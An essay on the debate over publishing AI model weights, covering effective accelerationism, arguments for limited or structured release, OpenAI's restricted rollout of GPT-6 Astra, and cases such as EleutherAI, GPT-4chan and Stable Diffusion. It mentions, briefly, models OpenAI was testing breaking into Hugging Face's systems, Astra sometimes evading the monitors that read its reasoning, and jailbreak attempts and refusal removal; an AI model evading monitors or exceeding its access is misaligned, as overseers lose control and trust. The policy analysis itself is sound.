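Even where the theorem applies exactly, it does not imply that anyone's life improves. Fitness is measured by number of offspring, so farmed chickens have very high fitness, as does a computer virus that copies itself efficiently.

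The theorem also doesn't show that a population will survive. Suppose type B has a 5% chance in every generation of catching a disease that kills all of its members. It still multiplies by an average of 1.14 per generation (0.95 × 1.2), which is more than type A's 1.0. But its chance of lasting 100 generations is 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.6%. The average is high because the population becomes enormous in the few cases where it survives, even though it dies out in nearly all the others. Humanity is a single population, so it can't make up for extinction in most cases with growth in a few.

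Trying different approaches is much safer when failures stay local. If one restaurant serves a terrible new dish, its customers can eat elsewhere. Verdon thinks that trying different COVID policies in different states helped the United States find a good balance faster than China did with its single national policy. A bad policy in one state did much of its damage there, although infected people travelled, whereas a published model that helped somebody make a new virus could do damage everywhere.

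### Why the founders distrust control from the top

Jezos and bayeslord think that the system governments try to regulate is too complex for the simple models they use. Officials see only part of what is happening, and information degrades as it passes up a hierarchy. Even a government that watched everything would have to simplify what it saw so that people could understand it. They also think that corruption at the top spreads through everything below.

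Verdon explains the last point to Lex Fridman with an example from quantum computing. Quantum computers are very sensitive to noise, so engineers spread each piece of information over many parts to keep damage to one part from destroying it. He wants power over AI spread out for the same reason. A few weeks before the conversation, a few board members had nearly brought down OpenAI, which he regards as the kind of failure that a concentrated system makes more likely.

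These are good reasons to doubt anyone who claims they can plan an economy, but they count for less against a particular prohibition. Evidence that lead poisons children was enough for a government to ban it in petrol without predicting the whole economy. Similarly, a developer does not need a model of civilisation to decide against publishing a program for designing nerve agents.

Verdon refuses to estimate the probability that AI will kill most people, because he considers society too chaotic for anyone to calculate it. If so, it should also be too chaotic for him to know that faster growth will turn out well. He does compare risks when it suits his argument, for example when he says that a small group seizing control of AI is much more likely than a science-fiction disaster. He may be right, but that comparison is an estimate of risk like the ones he rejects.

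### From accelerating technology to publishing code

The *Notes* do not mention open source. Someone could accept every step of the argument so far and still keep a program private, because a company that keeps its code secret can also compete in a market. An accelerationist needs further premises to conclude that a developer should publish a particular piece of code.

One argument for openness is that it raises variance. Verdon describes research as a search in which more people looking in different places find more. He wants "every hacker out there, every grad student, every kid in their mom's basement" to have AI systems to work with. In a 2023 conversation, a speaker named Amjad called the leak of a model's weights "amazing" and wanted more leaks.

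This premise is plausible, and open models have allowed people outside large companies to do research. But downloading weights does not always produce much variety. Thousands of developers may adapt the same model because none can afford to train another, and their versions then share its weaknesses. An accelerationist who cares about variance should value ten independently trained models more than ten thousand versions of one.

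Another premise is that delaying AI causes deaths. According to a contributor to *what is up with e acc*, most supporters expect new technology to make people's lives longer and better, and see a ban on AI as equivalent to a ban on penicillin. They also think a rogue AI is so unlikely that the lives AI could save far outnumber the deaths they expect from one.

For a publisher, the calculation depends on how much a particular release would speed up progress. Suppose that publishing a biological model now would save 10,000 lives through earlier medicines, but that an attacker might use it to kill a million people. Publishing saves lives on balance only if the chance of that attack is below 1%. If drug companies could get most of the benefit through an API, the release itself might save only 1,000 lives, and the chance would have to be below 0.1%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate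 why a general belief that AI saves lives is not enough to decide whether to publish. If that belief is right, though, withholding a model also leads to deaths, though nobody can usually identify the victims.

Accelerationists also assume that competing AIs will check one another. Verdon wants open models to stay close behind the leading companies' models, so that no company can dominate the technology. This "adversarial equilibrium" is his main reason for supporting open source, because he fears a cartel of large companies and the government more than misuse. But rivals can check one another only if they can respond in time, and competition for customers does not help people whom an attacker has already poisoned.

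Without these premises, acceleration can just as easily favour closed companies. Training a leading model is expensive, and a company that sells access can put the income towards the next one. Secrecy may also reassure investors that competitors will not copy the work. An accelerationist who thought that the largest training runs mattered most could reasonably want a few rich companies to keep their weights private and go faster. Verdon kept Extropic's work secret in its early days. Andreessen's first essay supports large companies, start-ups and open source together, and so avoids the choice between openness and secrecy that a developer must make when deciding whether to upload a file.

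### Objections and replies

Critics often accuse e/acc of deriving an "ought" from an "is". Even if the universe favours growth, people may have good reasons to resist it. A commenter on the *Notes* imagines a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because the "will of the universe" is for her body to feed other living things. The doctor's science might be accurate, but it would not justify letting her die.

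Verdon replied to Fridman that people can disbelieve in gravity but cannot disobey it, and that thermodynamics likewise applies whether they like it or not. The analogy does not help his case much. Accepting a physical law still leaves people choices, as it does for engineers who build aircraft, and if growth were as unavoidable as falling, it would not need a movement to defend it against regulators.

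Verdon gives a better answer elsewhere in the interview, where he says that the process which produced life and civilisation "is good and we should keep it going". This is openly a value judgement, so it does not try to get an "ought" from physics, and it is attractive to anyone who would like more people to live well. But it has to compete with other values, and Verdon seems to accept this. A critic notes in *on the debate between jezos and leahy* that Verdon briefly admitted that growth and free energy are not the only things he values for their own sake.

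Others accuse the movement of indifference to human survival, and they can point to much in the *Notes*. Jezos and bayeslord write that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", meaning that intelligence need not exist in human bodies, and they compare attachment to the human form with the old belief that the sun goes round the Earth. They also dismiss the worry that unconscious machines might replace conscious beings, because they expect consciousness to be a competitive advantage. They offer no evidence for this, and unconscious software already outcompetes people at many tasks.

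A defender of the movement in *based beff jezos and the accelerationists* calls it a smear to say that its views imply approval of murderous AI. According to this defender, Jezos thinks a world with less consciousness has less value, so killing everyone would be a loss. That answers the charge of malice, but it leaves open whether Jezos would object to conscious machines gradually replacing humans.

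In the Lex Fridman interview, Verdon says he expects people to combine with AI. Fridman raises an argument by Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, that natural selection may favour AIs over humans. Verdon answers that customers do the selecting, because companies keep running the models that customers find useful, much as people bred wolves into friendly dogs.

The comparison works reasonably well for a model on a company's servers, because the company can retire it. Once people have the weights, each of them can select for something different. This kind of selection produced the thousands of models on Hugging Face whose refusals users have removed. Some of those users presumably had innocent reasons, but none of them needed the developer's agreement.

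Another objection is that going faster helps only if development is heading in the right direction. Verdon told Fridman that the market makes companies cautious. He argued that whoever deploys an AI system should be liable for what it does, so customers will avoid unreliable products and pay independent auditors to test them. He rejected a proposal that governments and companies spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety, because he thinks companies will learn through competition how much safety they need.

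Fridman objected that markets contain manipulation and bad information, and Verdon answered that free speech corrects this. But even perfectly informed buyers may be willing to harm other people. A gang that buys a reliable hacking tool knows what it is getting, and liability will not deter a gang that the police cannot find. Markets encourage caution best when a bad product would hurt the customer.

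Verdon sometimes defends a more modest position. He told Fridman that he would support work on AI safety if nobody else were doing it, and that the best balance between central control and decentralisation always lies somewhere in the middle. On this view, e/acc pushes hard for speed only because others were pushing hard for restraint. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposes a variant called d/acc, which would speed up defensive technologies in particular. A counterweight can be useful in politics, but a developer still has to know whether a particular release would improve the balance or worsen it.

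### What Verdon says about dangerous technology

Fridman asked Verdon whether anonymous people with language models might start a revolution from a basement with armies of bots. Verdon first defended free speech for the models themselves, saying they may eventually have good ideas about how to run society. When Fridman pressed him, he proposed that platforms label bots and certify human users, who could keep their names private. This would leave the models available and rely on platforms for protection. It might work against fake accounts on a large social network, but there is no obvious equivalent for a model that helps its user make a weapon at home.

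Verdon also criticised President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. He thought it treated open-source language models as dual-use technologies that the government should control, and would make everyone register their GPUs, the chips that run AI models. This overstates what the order did. It required reports from companies training the most powerful models and from owners of very large computing clusters, and began a public inquiry into open weights. Verdon worried that extra friction would discourage hobbyists, some of whom might later make important discoveries, including about safety. That is a real drawback of regulation, but it has to be weighed against the dangers of a given release.

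Connor Leahy challenged Verdon more directly in a three-hour debate, which ML Street Talk published in February 2024 as *Showdown Between e/acc Leader And Doomer*. Leahy had co-founded EleutherAI, the collective that released GPT-J, and had since become a prominent campaigner against the uncontrolled development of AI. He first asked whether governments should ban any technology at all. According to a viewer's notes in *my thoughts on the beff jezos connor leahy debate*, Verdon took some time to reply but eventually agreed that some bans might be right.

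Because Verdon concedes that some technologies are too dangerous to allow, he can no longer rely on a general argument for variance. He has to say what makes a technology dangerous enough to restrict.

Leahy then asked whether the designs for the F-16 fighter aircraft should be open source, and whether people should open-source an AI that could design one. The viewer recorded no clear answer from Verdon, and thought Leahy was trying to trap him. A commenter on the notes disagreed, and thought Verdon naively believed that open source does no harm. As the commenter also said, the F-16 is a poor example, because anyone who downloaded the blueprints would still need a factory, an engine and a runway. A program that designs a poison is a harder test, because its user needs much less equipment.

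Leahy and Verdon also discussed a machine that could destroy the universe. Leahy used such examples to argue that a civilisation that keeps taking risks without ruling out the fatal outcomes will eventually destroy itself. The viewer thought this unfair, because people can keep developing AI for now and stop if it becomes dangerous. Verdon argued something similar. He did not oppose policy and better institutions, but said it was "far too early" for them. When Leahy asked how anyone would know the right time, Verdon answered only that it had not come yet.

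Waiting for evidence of harm before imposing restrictions is sensible for many kinds of research, because a laboratory can end a project when it finds a problem. It is a much weaker argument for publishing weights, because the developer can't take them back. It has also become harder to argue that restrictions are premature since Anthropic had to ban users over possible biological weapons work, which it could not have done if they had been running published weights.

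### The movement in 2025 and 2026

Verdon says e/acc has no formal organisation, and he encourages people to start their own versions of it. This makes its size and influence hard to judge. After Donald Trump won the presidential election in November 2024, several technology executives welcomed the prospect of less regulation, and Mark Pincus, the founder of the games company Zynga, mentioned effective accelerationism. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, and his administration's AI plan that year encouraged open models. Supporters of e/acc had wanted both, but so had many businesses that had no interest in the movement's ideas about thermodynamics.

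The alliance between advocates of speed and advocates of openness came under strain in 2026, when the administration considered acting against open models and Andreessen's firm signed a letter defending them.

Verdon has turned his interest in thermodynamics into a business, Extropic. In October 2025 the company presented its first hardware, which computes using random fluctuations in electronic circuits, and released open-source software for simulating the hardware. Verdon has discussed the physics behind e/acc and the case for pausing AI in an interview Manifold recorded for the documentary *Machine God*. Bayeslord was still anonymous when Verdon spoke to Fridman, and Verdon hoped that would never change.

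## The case for withholding or limiting some releases

Verdon conceded to Leahy that some bans on technology might be right. People who favour withholding AI models start from the same idea but differ over how much to withhold and for how long. Seger and colleagues think open source has been good for most software, and would withhold only some highly capable models, perhaps for a limited time. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, want developers to show that a model is safe before they open it up. Buterin would change which technologies people build first. OpenAI sells access to its leading models but reserves their full hacking abilities for users it has vetted, and Dario Amodei keeps Anthropic's weights private without supporting a ban on anyone else's. All of these positions are compatible with supporting open source in general.

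### The argument step by step

Most of these positions rest on something like the following argument, which draws on Seger and colleagues:

1. Some capabilities would let a few people do harm on a large scale, for instance by helping them make a biological weapon or attack a power grid.
2. A developer cannot undo a release.
3. Defences take time to build and install.
4. Tests before release can reveal at least some of these capabilities.
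5. So a developer should test a model before publishing it, and hold it back if the tests find a capability that society can't yet defend against.

The harm in step 1 has to be extreme, by which Seger and colleagues mean serious physical harm or the disruption of services that a society depends on. Most fraud and plagiarism would not qualify. In 2023 they thought existing models had arguably not reached that level, so their argument was partly a forecast.

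They think AI differs from ordinary software at step 3. The maintainer of a program can often fix a flaw with a few lines of code, but a flaw in a model takes longer to study and may have no simple fix. Other defences, such as a new vaccine, can take years to develop.

In step 4, Seger and colleagues want developers to test what other people could turn the model into by fine-tuning it, as well as the finished model with its refusals in place. A developer would therefore have to remove the refusals, train the model for a harmful task and measure how well it performs.

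Step 2 matters more than it may seem to, as some made-up numbers illustrate. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of enabling a disaster. Publishing it would bring 100 units of benefit if it is harmless and do 1,000 units of harm if it is dangerous. Three months of testing would show whether the model is dangerous, but the delay would reduce the benefit by 10 units.

publish now: 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000 = 45

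test first: 0.95 × 90 = 85.5

Publishing at once is worthwhile on average, but testing first is nearly twice as good. If the developer could withdraw a dangerous model after it had done only 50 units of harm, publishing at once would be worth 92.5, and the test would not justify the delay. Real tests also miss some dangerous models. A test that caught them only half the time would reduce the value of testing first to 60.5, which is still better than the 45 from publishing at once.

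### Information hazards

Bostrom, whose essay on a vulnerable world alarmed bayeslord, had earlier named the general worry behind step 1. His *Information Hazards* (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". He observes that people commonly favour spreading knowledge by default and easily overlook these hazards because they are subtler than physical threats.

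*Types of information hazards* summarises several of the types that Bostrom distinguishes. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details. An attention hazard comes from pointing people towards something dangerous, even if it is already known.

Withholding a file does not prevent all of these types of hazard. Suppose a laboratory discovers that its model can design nerve agents. The designs are a data hazard. A paper explaining that the method works, with every formula removed, is still an idea hazard. If the laboratory then holds a press conference to explain why it is withholding the model, it creates an attention hazard. Explaining the reasons for secrecy can reveal part of the secret, but outsiders need that explanation to judge whether the reasons are good.

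The concept of an information hazard identifies a possible harm from publishing but does not measure how large it is. Many chemistry textbooks contain information hazards, and hardly anyone would withdraw them. The concept also fits model weights imperfectly, because a file of numbers is not a true statement. Weights are hazardous because of what people can do with them, so a developer may be able to reduce the hazard by controlling how people use the model.

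### Structured access

In a 2022 chapter on what he called structured access, AI governance researcher Toby Shevlane argued that AI software is a tool as well as information, and that people can use it without having a copy. Debates about publication had treated AI mainly as information, which a developer either releases or withholds.

The developer then has to restrict what people do with the system and stop them from getting round the restrictions by altering or reverse engineering the software. Shevlane thought cloud services suited both tasks much better than software on a user's own computer, where the user can change anything. He wanted to keep dangerous capabilities out of general circulation while leaving the safe ones available to everybody.

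Stallman objects to this arrangement because the operator controls the user's computing. Shevlane would presumably agree that the operator has this control, since the method depends on it. They disagree about whether some uses are dangerous enough to justify it.

### Sharing a model without publishing it

Seger and colleagues consider three claimed benefits of open source and look for safer ways to get them. The first is that outsiders can examine open models for faults, and they suggest giving researchers and auditors special access to closed models for the same purpose. The second is that openness speeds up useful work. They hope that access designed for other developers, along with secure collaborations, would provide some of that benefit. The third is that openness spreads control over AI, which they propose to do by involving more people in development and evaluation and putting major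 decisions under democratic oversight. They also recommend staged release, which OpenAI had tried with GPT-2.

Supporters of limiting releases admit that the alternatives to open release have shortcomings. Auditors with special access may learn as much as they would from a downloaded copy, if the developer lets them look closely enough. Proposals for sharing control, such as oversight panels, are a much poorer substitute, because a panel member depends on the developer or the government to listen, while someone with a copy of the model can ignore its developer.

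Özcan and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, propose tiered access to AI models. Most models could stay open to everyone. If a model crossed a safety threshold but had clear scientific value, only researchers with checked credentials could download it, much as UK Biobank shares medical data. Other people could experiment with it in a sandbox, without access to the weights. A developer that could not release a model safely in any tier would withhold it.

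The leak of Meta's first LLaMA model suggests that the download tier is the weakest part of this plan. Özcan and colleagues have higher hopes for technical protections, such as training that makes a model hard to modify for harmful uses, but acknowledge that these are at an early stage.

They want AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models, to set the thresholds with help from specialists in fields such as chemical weapons. One template is the UK institute's "safety case", in which a developer states exactly what it claims about a system's safety, supplies evidence, and explains why the evidence supports the claim.

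Özcan and colleagues examined developers' practice in mid-2025 and found no common standard. Mistral, a French company that publishes weights, had a framework for moderating what users type but none for testing dangerous capabilities. Meta had a safety framework but released its Llama 4 models without publishing an assessment against it. Anthropic had flagged its closed model Opus 4 as carrying a potentially high risk of helping with weapons such as biological ones. DeepSeek's open model R1 scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks. As Özcan and colleagues note, those benchmarks don't measure the risk Anthropic was worried about, so R1 was not necessarily more dangerous. There was no shared test that could show whether it was.

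Özcan and colleagues would also prepare for misuse that is not prevented, with tighter checks on laboratory equipment and materials and teams that watch for AI-enabled attacks.

### Buterin's d/acc

Buterin focuses mainly on defences of this kind. His November 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*, published the month after Andreessen's manifesto, set out d/acc, the idea of speeding up technologies that make people easier to protect than to attack. The "d" can stand for defence, decentralisation, democracy or differential.

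He would speed up the development of infrastructure that keeps working when someone cuts the central supply, such as local power and satellite internet. Against disease, he wants cleaner indoor air, early detection of outbreaks and faster vaccine development. For computers, he favours cryptography and software that engineers can mathematically prove correct. He also wants tools that help people judge what to believe, such as Community Notes, which attaches corrections to posts on X when users who normally disagree agree that the corrections are helpful.

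Buterin tells supporters of e/acc that they can see d/acc as a more selective version of their own view. He shares Verdon's fear of concentrated power and dislikes plans to give one company or world body control of advanced AI. He also likes open tools that people can check for themselves.

Buterin doubts Verdon's prediction that competing AIs would hold one another in check. He has spent years trying to stop any single group or piece of software from dominating Ethereum, and the experience makes him worry that such a balance is unstable. He also thinks AI deserves more caution than earlier inventions, because it could become more capable than people and displace them.

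d/acc is easy to apply to specialised tools. It supports publishing a program that detects new viruses in waste water, but not one that designs them. It is harder to apply to a general-purpose model, because the same weights may do both. A developer who controls access can at least try to put defenders first, and OpenAI attempted this with GPT-6 Astra.

### How OpenAI limited GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its internal policy on dangerous capabilities, defines a "Critical" level for hacking. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit zero-days (flaws that a program's maintainers do not yet know about) in many well-protected real systems without human help. It also reaches this level if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a broad goal.

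OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. It kept testing the model but paused other internal work on it wherever that work did not meet stricter security rules.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra's training data might have included material from the benchmark, so it built a new version from 20 serious V8 flaws that had become public more recently. V8 is the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and in the process discovered and used two zero-days.

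Experts also tested Astra against a hardened browser and operating system. Astra built an attack that ran commands on a computer when the browser opened a web page, and another that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. OpenAI concluded that Astra was its first Critical model.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September with different limits for different users. The general version reviews code and fixes flaws, but OpenAI said this version would refuse to write proof-of-concept exploits, which prove that a flaw is real by attacking it, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). The full capabilities went first to a small group of "alpha testers". These were people and organisations responsible for critical infrastructure, including the US government, an OpenAI spokesperson said in Forlini's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's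 advanced cyber features* (2026). The company would not name the organisations.

None of these arrangements involves releasing the weights. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful requests, runs separate programs that screen for misuse, and looks for abusive accounts afterwards. Accounts it considers risky get more refusals. OpenAI reports that when testers tried to trick the models into helping with forbidden hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. The other protections might have stopped some of the 8.5% that Astra did not refuse.

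OpenAI planned to widen access through Daybreak, its programme for security professionals. In August it had divided Daybreak into two tiers, which it describes in *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows*. Daybreak Blue removes the screening that ordinary users face, and Daybreak Red offers models trained specially for security work.

Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* gives OpenAI's completion rates for a set of sensitive requests. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them for ordinary users and 2% for Blue users, because the model itself still refused. GPT-5.6-Cyber, the specialised model for Red users, completed 95%.

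In November OpenAI gave selected Red customers GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained for security research. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of the tasks in one test of remote attacks, while Astra refused all of them, even with Blue access. So two months after launching Astra, OpenAI still limited its strongest hacking capabilities to selected customers.

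These limits hinder defenders. OpenAI acknowledged that the limits would block some legitimate work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Hugging Face's staff had already asked Anthropic's models for help in July, after models that OpenAI was testing broke into the company's systems. Forlini reports that Anthropic's models refused, so the staff used an open Chinese model. Some security researchers complain that the limits on Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open models without guardrails, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, which relays TechCrunch's reporting.

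Vetted access has nevertheless helped some defenders. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* reports that CERT Polska, a Polish security team, used the company's models to help find six flaws in router software, which the manufacturer then fixed. In *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, OpenAI also promised $1 billion in subsidised access, training and other support for people who protect essential services. This could help a small hospital or water company that would otherwise struggle to pay, provided OpenAI approves its access before an attack.

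### When to stop waiting

Critics object that precaution has no natural stopping point, because a developer can always imagine a worse misuse or run another test, and nobody can prove that a model is safe. This objection applies especially to Özcan and colleagues, who want developers to release a model openly only if there is credible evidence that they can manage its risks. Özcan and colleagues also warn against treating the absence of a catastrophe so far as evidence of safety. They accept that some future models may never qualify for open release, which would leave most of the world without access to them.

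*Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, reverses the burden of proof. It would permit powerful open models by default and restrict one only if it posed an unacceptable risk that cheaper measures could not reduce. It argues that people would not accept limits on groceries or electricity because of a speculative harm, and should not accept them on AI.

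One reply is that waiting has drawbacks, so it should end when they outweigh the expected gain. In the earlier example, a perfect test is worth a three-month delay only if the chance of disaster is above about 1%; otherwise, the developer should publish at once. People will disagree about the real probability, but they can argue about it with evidence.

Seger and colleagues add that a model that is too risky to publish today may become safe to publish as defences improve. This answers the objection better if the developer says in advance which defence or test result would allow publication. OpenAI promised to expand access to Astra once it was confident of "the right calibration", but it did not publish a measure of that calibration.

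The commentary's argument that the dangers are speculative has also become weaker. In August 2025, its author could write that even the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages. That is hard to maintain about hacking now that a general-purpose model can find and exploit unknown flaws in a hardened browser. But evidence of one kind of danger does not justify restrictions aimed at another, so a developer who withholds a model for fear of biological weapons still needs evidence of that risk.

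### Who runs the tests

A developer that tests its own model may understate the danger because it wants to sell the model, or exaggerate it because a dangerous model sounds impressive and strict rules would hurt its open competitors. OpenAI judges how dangerous its own models are and decides which customers may have the strongest ones, and Forlini reports that it sees sales for defensive security as a critical source of revenue.

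Outsiders can check some of the results. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, gave a high-severity rating to 81 flaws that OpenAI's researchers had found with GPT-6 Cyber. But the benchmark scores come from OpenAI, and International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* notes that independent verification is limited so far. OpenAI has also published unfavourable results, admitting in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra can sometimes evade the monitors that read its reasoning when testers instruct it to try. This candour is some reason to trust the company, though it still chooses which tests to run.

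Independent testing is the obvious remedy, and people on both sides would accept it. OpenAI promised in August to have government agencies and selected safety organisations test Astra. The AI Frontiers commentary is critical of precaution, but it says governments could, if necessary, require outside evaluations before release and a written account of the decision. Supporters of open release have no advantage here, because a company that publishes weights also usually does its own testing, and may not test them at all.

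### Where to draw the line

The same commentary calls the thresholds in many proposed laws arbitrary. Several of these laws exempt models that were cheap to train or needed little computing power. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold faces uncertain liability and has no clear way to comply, even if the model is barely more capable than an exempt one. Urbina and colleagues' work on chemical weapons, which used fairly modest tools, showed that computing power is also a poor guide to danger.

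A threshold that describes the harmful ability itself avoids part of this problem. OpenAI's Critical level refers to what a model can do to well-protected systems, whatever it cost to train. The company first published its framework in December 2023, well before it had a model like Astra, so it had less opportunity to tailor the rules to a particular product. Somebody still has to decide how many systems count as "many" and how well protected they must be. Specialists may also disagree about which danger to measure. Özcan and colleagues compare two 2025 reports on AI and biological weapons, from the US National Academies and the research organisation RAND. Both found that an attacker using current systems would still need considerable expertise, but RAND, which looked at general-purpose language models, was much more alarmed than the National Academies, which had concentrated on specialised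 design tools.

Any cutoff will treat some similar cases differently, as a speed limit does, and people can accept that if a misjudged case does little harm. Structured access keeps the harm fairly small because a developer can correct a mistake the following week. A badly placed threshold for publishing weights does far more harm, since it either deprives everyone of a useful model or allows a dangerous one to be released irreversibly.

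## Release decisions and the reasons given for them

OpenAI had a written threshold to apply to Astra, but most earlier publishers had none, and several worked out their reasons in blog posts, interviews and online arguments. Their statements from the time are the best evidence of why they acted, although people seldom publish an unflattering reason. Explanations they gave later are less reliable. Critics may still be right about a motive they infer, but they need better evidence than the fact that the publisher benefited.

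### EleutherAI's language models

OpenAI described GPT-3 in a 2020 paper but did not release the weights. That July, Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao started a chat server for people who wanted to reproduce the model openly. According to the history on EleutherAI's website, the group released GPT-Neo and GPT-J in 2021 and, in early 2022, GPT-NeoX-20B, which was for a time the world's largest open-source language model.

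Critics worried that cheap, convincing text could fill the internet with propaganda. EleutherAI let anyone download its models instead of limiting them to approved researchers or offering them through an API. InfoQ (2021) reported that Leahy answered concerns about misuse in a post on the group's blog.

EleutherAI's *Why release a large language model* gives AI safety research as the main reason for release. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside a model, need its weights. Some abilities appear only in large models, so small ones are a poor substitute. EleutherAI also reasoned that, because GPT-3 had existed for some time without a catastrophe, models of that size were safe enough to study, and that researchers should study them before more dangerous ones arrived.

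The group thought withholding was futile. It argued that more than 99% of the damage from GPT-3 was done when OpenAI published the paper, which showed that anyone with enough money could build such a model by enlarging a known design. It listed six comparable models from other organisations. It also guessed that the most dangerous 1% of bad actors would do over 99% of the harm, and said they could build their own models. It noted that troll farms already produced propaganda cheaply, and that a company that put its model behind a paid API could claim to have helped with safety while giving up almost nothing.

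If the guess about bad actors is right, keeping a model from everybody else prevents at most 1% of the harm. But EleutherAI had no data to support the guess, and a free model can change who is able to do harm. *Publication decisions for large language models* estimates that OpenAI's secrecy about its training code delayed EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX-20B by about two months and Meta's own large model by about two weeks. Both delays were short, but the longer one affected EleutherAI, which had fewer resources.

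EleutherAI ruled out releasing a model of unprecedented size, such as one with a quadrillion parameters (more than 5,000 times as many as GPT-3), because nobody could know what it might do. So the group was never absolutist, because its case for releasing models depended on similar ones already existing elsewhere.

Leahy had made a similar argument while the group was still trying to reproduce GPT-3. VentureBeat's *Meet the people trying to replicate and open source OpenAI's GPT-3* quotes him as saying that convincing digital content would keep getting cheaper whether or not EleutherAI released a model. In a later statement to the US Senate, Biderman said the founders felt OpenAI's secrecy stifled innovation, specifically research on the capabilities, limitations and biases of language models. This is compatible with the 2021 post but emphasizes innovation more.

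Researchers with little money got models they could take apart. So did a YouTuber.

### GPT-4chan

Yannic Kilcher, a machine learning researcher with a popular YouTube channel, fine-tuned GPT-J on posts from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board, an anonymous forum full of racist and antisemitic talk. Mellor (2022), in *‘This breaches every principle of human research ethics’*, put the training data at 134.5 million posts. Kilcher then ran bots on the board without disclosing that they were bots. They wrote more than 30,000 posts in a few days. On 3 June 2022 he released a video about the project and uploaded the weights to Hugging Face. He published code for running the model but withheld the code for the bots.

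He called his model "the most horrible model on the internet", and his documentation strongly advised against using it in the real world without strict limits (The Gradient, 2022). He offered researchers the records of the bots' conversations if they emailed him, and he could have done the same with the weights. Before the release, he contacted Hugging Face, which was building a "gating" feature to restrict who could download a model. The feature was not ready, and an employee later said the company should probably have asked him to wait.

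At the time, Kilcher called the project a "prank" and also said the model was useful for research. When KCramer asked on Hugging Face, in *Decision to Post*, why he had let the model write 30,000 unfiltered posts, Kilcher replied that the site only stored the model and had nothing to do with the experiment. He challenged another critic to name a harm that people could not already cause with GPT-2, GPT-J or a list of swear words. This is an argument about marginal risk, the harm a release adds to what is already possible.

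Andrey Kurenkov, who wrote The Gradient's account, answered that Kilcher had saved other people the work. The project took about three months, so anyone else who wanted a hate-speech bot gained a real head start. Kurenkov was also unimpressed by Kilcher's claim that his model beat GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. All of these models did worse than random guessing on the multiple-choice part, and Kurenkov thought training on gibberish would have improved the score even more.

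Hugging Face changed its decision on the model twice within days. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, disapproved of the experiment but first kept the model online, provided it carried clear warnings and visitors could not try it on the site. He thought it might help researchers study both language models and the "dark corners of the web". Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a doctor and safety researcher, wanted a registration system like those hospitals use for patient data, in which applicants describe their research and sign an agreement. Hugging Face rushed out its gating feature, then blocked the model completely. In *Moderating Model Marketplaces*, Gorwa and Veale (2023) note that the company had no content policy to apply.

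By then people had downloaded the model over 1,400 times, and one user had uploaded a copy to the Internet Archive. A participant in the later discussion *Conditions for availability* suggested restoring access for people who stated what research they planned. This might have been a good rule in May, before so many people had copies.

Stanford professors Liang and Reich (2022) had gathered 360 signatures by 5 July for an open letter condemning Kilcher for secretly posting hateful text through bots. They accepted that someone might reasonably train a model on toxic speech, for example to detect it, and took no position on whether that person should publish the model.

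Kurenkov inferred from the project's text chat and a later tweet that Kilcher wanted, or at least expected, to provoke people. Participants in the chat partly anticipated anger from AI ethics researchers but never discussed possible harms, and Kilcher tweeted afterwards that those researchers were "just mad I Rick rolled them", meaning that he had pranked them. But Kilcher earned no advertising money from the video and had at first planned a research paper, and Kurenkov accepted that curiosity was part of his motive.

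Hugging Face has since adopted a content policy that bans, among other things, sexual content made without consent. It does not appear to enforce the policy fully, judging by 404 Media's *Hugging Face is hosting 5,000 nonconsensual AI models of real people*. Users had copied those models from another site.

### Stable Diffusion

In 2022 three companies with similar image generators chose different release policies. Google kept Imagen private because of "potential risks of misuse". OpenAI let people use DALL-E 2 on its own servers, with filters. Stability AI, a London start-up, gave researchers access to Stable Diffusion and then published the weights on 22 August.

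In a Taipei Times column (2022), Parmy Olson described using the model to make pictures of Boris Johnson dancing with a young woman and of the Palace of Westminster on fire. She thought some of her fakes might fool people.

Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* describes two safeguards that came with the model. A use-restricted licence made users responsible for using it ethically and legally. A filter, which users could adjust, removed images that "may not be desired by the model user". The filter protected users from seeing images they did not want, but did little to protect people whose faces users put into images.

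Emad Mostaque, who founded Stability AI, gave Olson his reasons the week before her column appeared. He did not want "a bunch of self-appointed people in Palo Alto" to control such models. He also thought a flood of fake images was coming anyway and people would learn to distrust pictures. He expected 99% of users to mean well, which would still leave 10,000 in every million who did not. When critics pointed to pornography and deepfakes, he replied that some people are "simply unpleasant and weird, but that's humanity" (quoted in Sifted). In October 2022, he called the model "one of the ultimate tools for freedom of expression" on the podcast Hard Fork.

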